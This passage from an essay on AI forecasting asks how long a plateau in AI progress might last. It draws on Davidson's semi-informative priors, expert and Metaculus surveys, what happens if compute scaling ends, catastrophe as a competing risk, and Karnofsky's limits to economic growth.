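People's estimates of the yearly chance can also fall without anything changing in the world. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the problem is fairly tractable, with a 2% chance of the plateau ending each year, and that it is stubborn, with a 0.05% chance. The plateau has a 14% chance of lasting 100 years if the problem is tractable and a 95% chance if it is stubborn. If 100 years pass without a transition, the odds are 95 to 14 that the problem is stubborn, a probability of 88%.

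The best estimate of the yearly chance starts at about 1%, the average of the two underlying rates. It falls to about 0.3% after 100 years and below 0.1% after 200, although neither rate has changed.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used similar reasoning to forecast AGI for Open Philanthropy. He asked what it would be reasonable to believe if one knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not succeeded. He left out everything known about how capable AI systems had become.

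The traditional way to answer such a question comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day so far. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

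Davidson kept the way the rule learns from failure and changed its starting point. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after *n* failed years it is

1/(N + n/v)

where *v* controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. He prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. With N at 100 and *v* at 1, this is exactly the slowing plateau above.

To choose N, he compared AGI with other ambitious goals and important inventions. One of his lists had 11 technologies that took a median of 75 years to complete. He settled on a range from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value, but considers all of these comparisons fairly weak.

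His full estimate also accounted for growth in the number of researchers and in computing power. In 2021 he put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with low estimates of 1% and 5% and high estimates of 18% and 35%. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the 2036 figure would fall to 4.6%.

His rule can imply very long waits. If *v* is 1, the rule counts only calendar years, and 2026 ends without AGI, then the chance that AGI takes more than another 300 years is 36% if N is 100, 55% if N is 300 and 78% if N is 1,000. These figures are probably much too high as forecasts, because they ignore everything researchers have achieved. But someone who distrusted all the evidence about recent progress would have little reason to rule out a plateau of several centuries.

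Davidson's rule also allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible. In one of his calculations, the probability of this starts at 20% in 1956 with N at 300, and 64 years of failure raise it only to 23%. Extending the calculation to 1,000 years of failure gives 52%, so people might wait a millennium and still not know whether AGI was impossible or only delayed.

### Counting research instead of years

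In another version of his model, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as one attempt, and assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This allows for AGI needing a little more research than people have already done, or a thousand times more.

Under this assumption, the yearly chance of success during a plateau depends on research effort. Suppose all AI research to date is equivalent to ten years of work at the present rate, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. If effort stays constant, the first year adds nearly 10% to the total and so counts as nearly ten attempts. By year 90 the total has grown tenfold, so another year of work counts as only one attempt, and the yearly chance of success has fallen from about 1% to 0.1%.

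About 71% of these plateaus would last more than 300 years, and half would last more than 10,000. With constant effort, they would all end eventually because the attempts would never stop, so this case resembles a slowing plateau. If effort instead shrank by 1% a year, only about 240 more attempts would ever be made and 79% of the plateaus would never end, which resembles a fading plateau.

### What forecasters expect

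Most forecasters expect AGI this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) and members of the public. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost.

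If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying these figures together gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The yearly chance implied by the panel's answers stays between about 1.7% and 2.7% through 2100, so it looks more steady than declining. The remaining 20% includes worlds where AGI arrives after 2100, worlds where a catastrophe comes first, and worlds where AGI exists but the panel can't agree that it does, so it is not an estimate of permanent stagnation.

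The survey also asked a question closer to transformative AI, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"), and level 10 is for events like the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. The total is a 35% chance of something at least as large as agriculture within 14 years, or about 3% a year. The most likely level was 8, which would count as a plateau by the standard used here if AI stayed there.

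The panel has been raising its estimates. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Recent progress has also been at the fast end of what they expected. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80% of tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

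Other groups expect AGI sooner, though they often mean something different by it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five of them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast in February 2026 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than in the forecasts from a year earlier, but in 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. The 2026 forecasts imply a yearly chance of roughly 7 to 10%, several times the expert panel's figure.

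Metaculus's definition of AGI requires general robotic skills, which could delay the date, but it does not require long projects or new scientific ideas. A system might meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The site also seems to attract people with a strong interest in AI.

The wording of a question can also make forecasts later. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of published AI researchers in 2023. The median answer gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047. Asked about automating every occupation, the researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079, even though an occupation is mostly a set of tasks. In 2022, researchers had also expected that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could by 2024 at the latest.

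80,000 Hours concludes that none of these groups is especially reliable. Most have a track record only on questions about the next few years, and nobody has one for forecasting technology 300 years ahead. The surveys are therefore better evidence about whether a plateau will begin than about how long it would last.

### If the build-up ends without AGI

Some people who expect AGI soon think that the yearly chance of getting it will fall sharply if it has not arrived by the early 2030s. Developers are currently increasing computing power, spending and research staff at rates they cannot keep up for much longer. This lets them try far more approaches each year than they ordinarily would, and they will try fewer if the build-up ends without AGI.

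In a third version of Davidson's model, each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system counts as one attempt. When that amount grows fivefold a year, there are about 160 attempts a year. If spending stopped growing and computation rose only through better chips, at the 1.49-fold annual rate described earlier, there would be about 40. If chips stopped improving as well, there would be none. So a yearly chance of success of 4% during the build-up would fall to about 1% when spending levelled off, and to zero if chips also stopped improving.

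This drop makes long plateaus much more likely. If the chance stayed at 4% a year, about six in a million plateaus would last 300 years. If it were 4% for eight years and 0.5% after that, 17% would. Nearly all of the difference comes from the chance after the build-up, and we can learn little about that from forecasts for the early 2030s.

Company leaders have made similar forecasts with the same condition. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in January 2026 that if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. That reasoning doesn't apply if the trend stops.

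The yearly chance of transformative AI would probably drop less than Davidson's compute version implies, because that version treats ever-larger training runs as the only source of progress. A stalled industry would still have its chips, its engineers and the knowledge from the build-up, and it could keep experimenting. Progress would be slower without new computing power, but the yearly chance would stay above zero.

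How much the end of scaling would lower the chance of AGI also depends on how likely scaling was to produce it. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling would lead to AGI. If they are right, AGI depends on ideas that could come in any decade, and the end of scaling would matter less. A crash in investment could still lower the chance of AGI, because much of the money for new ideas now comes from the companies doing the scaling.

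Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is probably several decades away. Epoch AI notes that people with long timelines can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are a poor guide to how close AGI is. It sees this disagreement about benchmarks as a crucial difference between Erdil and forecasters who expect AGI much sooner. On his view, the 2020s are less special, so the end of the decade would not change the yearly chance of AGI as much.

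A plateau might also end without any new capability, if existing AI spread widely enough. Some people claim that today's systems would transform the economy even if progress stopped. Dwarkesh Patel disagreed in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. After spending more than 100 hours trying to build small AI tools for his own production work, he concluded that big companies made little use of language models mainly because the models lacked fundamental abilities, rather than because managers were stubborn. Models have improved a great deal since then, but if he was right, a build-up that ended at that level would have left only slow diffusion and new research to end the plateau.

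### Catastrophe as another way out

A transition to transformative AI is only one way a plateau could end. Statisticians call the possible endings competing risks, because whichever comes first prevents the others. Suppose the yearly chance of a transition is 0.3%, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe destroying the civilisation that uses AI is 0.2%. A plateau then has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, and about 22% of plateaus would last more than 300 years. Of those that end, 60% would end in a transition and 40% in catastrophe, in proportion to the two yearly chances.

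The chance of catastrophe matters more when the chance of transition falls over time. The table uses the same three patterns as before, but the chance of transition starts at 0.3% and the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.2%.

| How the chance of transition changes | Plateaus lasting over 300 years | End in transition | End in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 22% | 60% | 40% |
| Slowing | 29% | 48% | 52% |
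| Fading | 34% | 37% | 63% |

The fading pattern alone would give a plateau a 37% chance of lasting for ever. Adding a small constant risk of catastrophe reduces that chance to zero. A plateau could therefore be permanent only if society became steadily safer as well as steadily less inventive, with both risks shrinking fast enough.

The two risks may not be independent, although the table assumes they are. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories would make a transition less likely for years, even if civilisation survived. Research can also raise both risks at once, since the biology that helps design vaccines can help design pathogens.

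Humanity's survival so far is poor evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to study the record if a catastrophe had wiped us out. So seventy years of failing to build AGI are stronger evidence about the chance of building it than eight decades without extinction from nuclear war are about the risk of that extinction.

Over the few centuries a plateau might last, nearly all of the risk to civilisation comes from people rather than natural disasters. Baum and colleagues use the frequency of major extinction events to argue that present-day civilisation is unlikely to last another billion years. But there have been only about five large mass extinctions in the last 500 million years, which works out at one chance in a million per century.

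### After a catastrophe

Some catastrophes would interrupt a plateau without determining how it ends. Baum and colleagues think it would be quite hard to kill everybody, though they stress that events that have never happened are difficult to judge. If half of all catastrophes only set civilisation back, and later generations rebuilt it with the same chances of transition and catastrophe as before, the share of plateaus with steady risks that eventually end in a transition would rise from 60% to 75%.

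Survivors would first need to be numerous enough to sustain a population. Estimates of the smallest viable population range from 150 to 40,000, and some researchers doubt there is a fixed number. Perhaps 70 people founded the populations of the Americas, and a similar number founded those of Polynesia, but both groups had hospitable environments. Scattered groups in distant bunkers could not help one another, so a world with many survivors might still contain no group large enough to last.

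Survivors would also need farming. Modern crops and livestock yield much more than the wild plants and animals that the first farmers used, and libraries contain farming instructions. Both would help most in the first few generations, before seeds died and books decayed. But survivors would inherit damaged soil, and much of the easily mined phosphorus would be gone.

If they failed in that early period, they could face a very long wait. According to Baum and colleagues, people with roughly modern minds have lived through three warm periods between ice ages, and farming appeared only in the present one. Such periods come about every 100,000 years, so if only one in three is suitable for inventing farming, the average gap between suitable ones is around 300,000 years. Baum and colleagues warn that the data are too sparse for firm conclusions, and greenhouse gases may prolong the present warm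 period for 30,000 to 500,000 years. Even so, a long enough collapse could make the plateau last longer than humanity has existed so far.

### Is the status quo stable?

Baum and colleagues conclude that a civilisation broadly like the present one is unlikely to last into the distant future and will probably either die out or change radically. Much of their case concerns millions or billions of years, by which time the Sun will have become hotter and larger, and Earth uninhabitable. Their more relevant argument for a plateau of a few centuries is that technology and society are changing quickly, and that farming and industry have each transformed civilisation before.

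They also accept that the status quo could last a long time if civilisation survives catastrophes better than they assume and if radical technologies and space travel prove elusive. But they think it at least as possible that they are overestimating its durability, because they are judging it from the inside.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill worries that stagnation at some levels of technology is unsustainable. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels until these ran out or the damage became severe, because they had no good replacement. Continued progress gave later generations nuclear and solar power. He thinks the present level has its own dangers, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A society that stopped here would face them year after year, without the better defences that further progress might bring.

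If the risk of catastrophe grows with time, a plateau ends sooner than the risk in its first century suggests. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every 100 years as resources run down and dangerous knowledge spreads. About 36% of civilisations would survive for 300 years, but only about 1% would survive for 500. If the risk stayed at 0.1%, about 61% would survive for 500 years.

Stagnation might also make some risks smaller. If nobody is inventing new weapons, defenders have time to catch up with the old ones. Better vaccines, air filters and disease surveillance would reduce the danger from engineered pandemics, and a world on an AI plateau could keep improving all three. MacAskill's argument is strongest when all technology stagnates, because a plateau in AI alone would still let people develop clean energy and medicine.

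### Limits to ordinary growth

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that the world economy cannot keep growing as it has. At 2% a year, it would double about every 35 years and be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky thinks people should be ready for growth to accelerate, stagnate or collapse.

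Karnofsky's argument limits growth over thousands of years, and a plateau of a few centuries would not come near that limit. Growth of 2% a year for 300 years multiplies output by about 380. That would make the world very rich, but his argument does not rule it out.

Energy could become a problem earlier. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If energy use also grew 380-fold, the extra heat would average about 15 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, roughly four times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add much less heat, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. Output has also been growing faster than energy use, but three more centuries of growth at 2% would still require people to produce far more value from each unit of energy.

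Growth may not stay at 2% a year, although incomes in the leading economies have long risen at about that rate. According to Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, most economic models that explain growth produce a constant rate only if one parameter has exactly the right value. If it is slightly too high, growth accelerates without limit, and if it is slightly too low, growth fades to zero. Models commonly avoid this problem by assuming that the population grows at a constant rate for ever, but the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century.

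Economists nevertheless expect something close to the old trend. In a survey that the report describes, they forecast on average that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year until 2100. All of them thought growth was at least 90% likely to stay below 5%. The survey did not show them figures from before 1900, when growth had been speeding up for thousands of years, and did not ask about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy itself concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible.

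One reply to Karnofsky is that growth could slow without stopping. In this "simmer scenario", the economy grows by 0.2 to 0.5% a year for about 25,000 years, the time light takes to reach the nearest other galaxy. After that, growth would continue as fast as people could spread to new galaxies. Even 0.5% a year for 25,000 years would produce no more than one present-day economy per atom, though whether an atom could ever support anything like that is highly speculative.

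The simmer scenario makes it easier for an AI plateau to last for centuries but harder for it to last for ever. At 0.2% growth a year, output would not even double in 300 years, and there would be little new money for research. If growth of 2% brings an invention as important as the computer every 50 years, growth of 0.2% might bring one every 500, so a 300-year plateau would probably include one at most. But 25,000 years would include about 50. Even if each had only a 5% chance of leading to transformative AI, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did.
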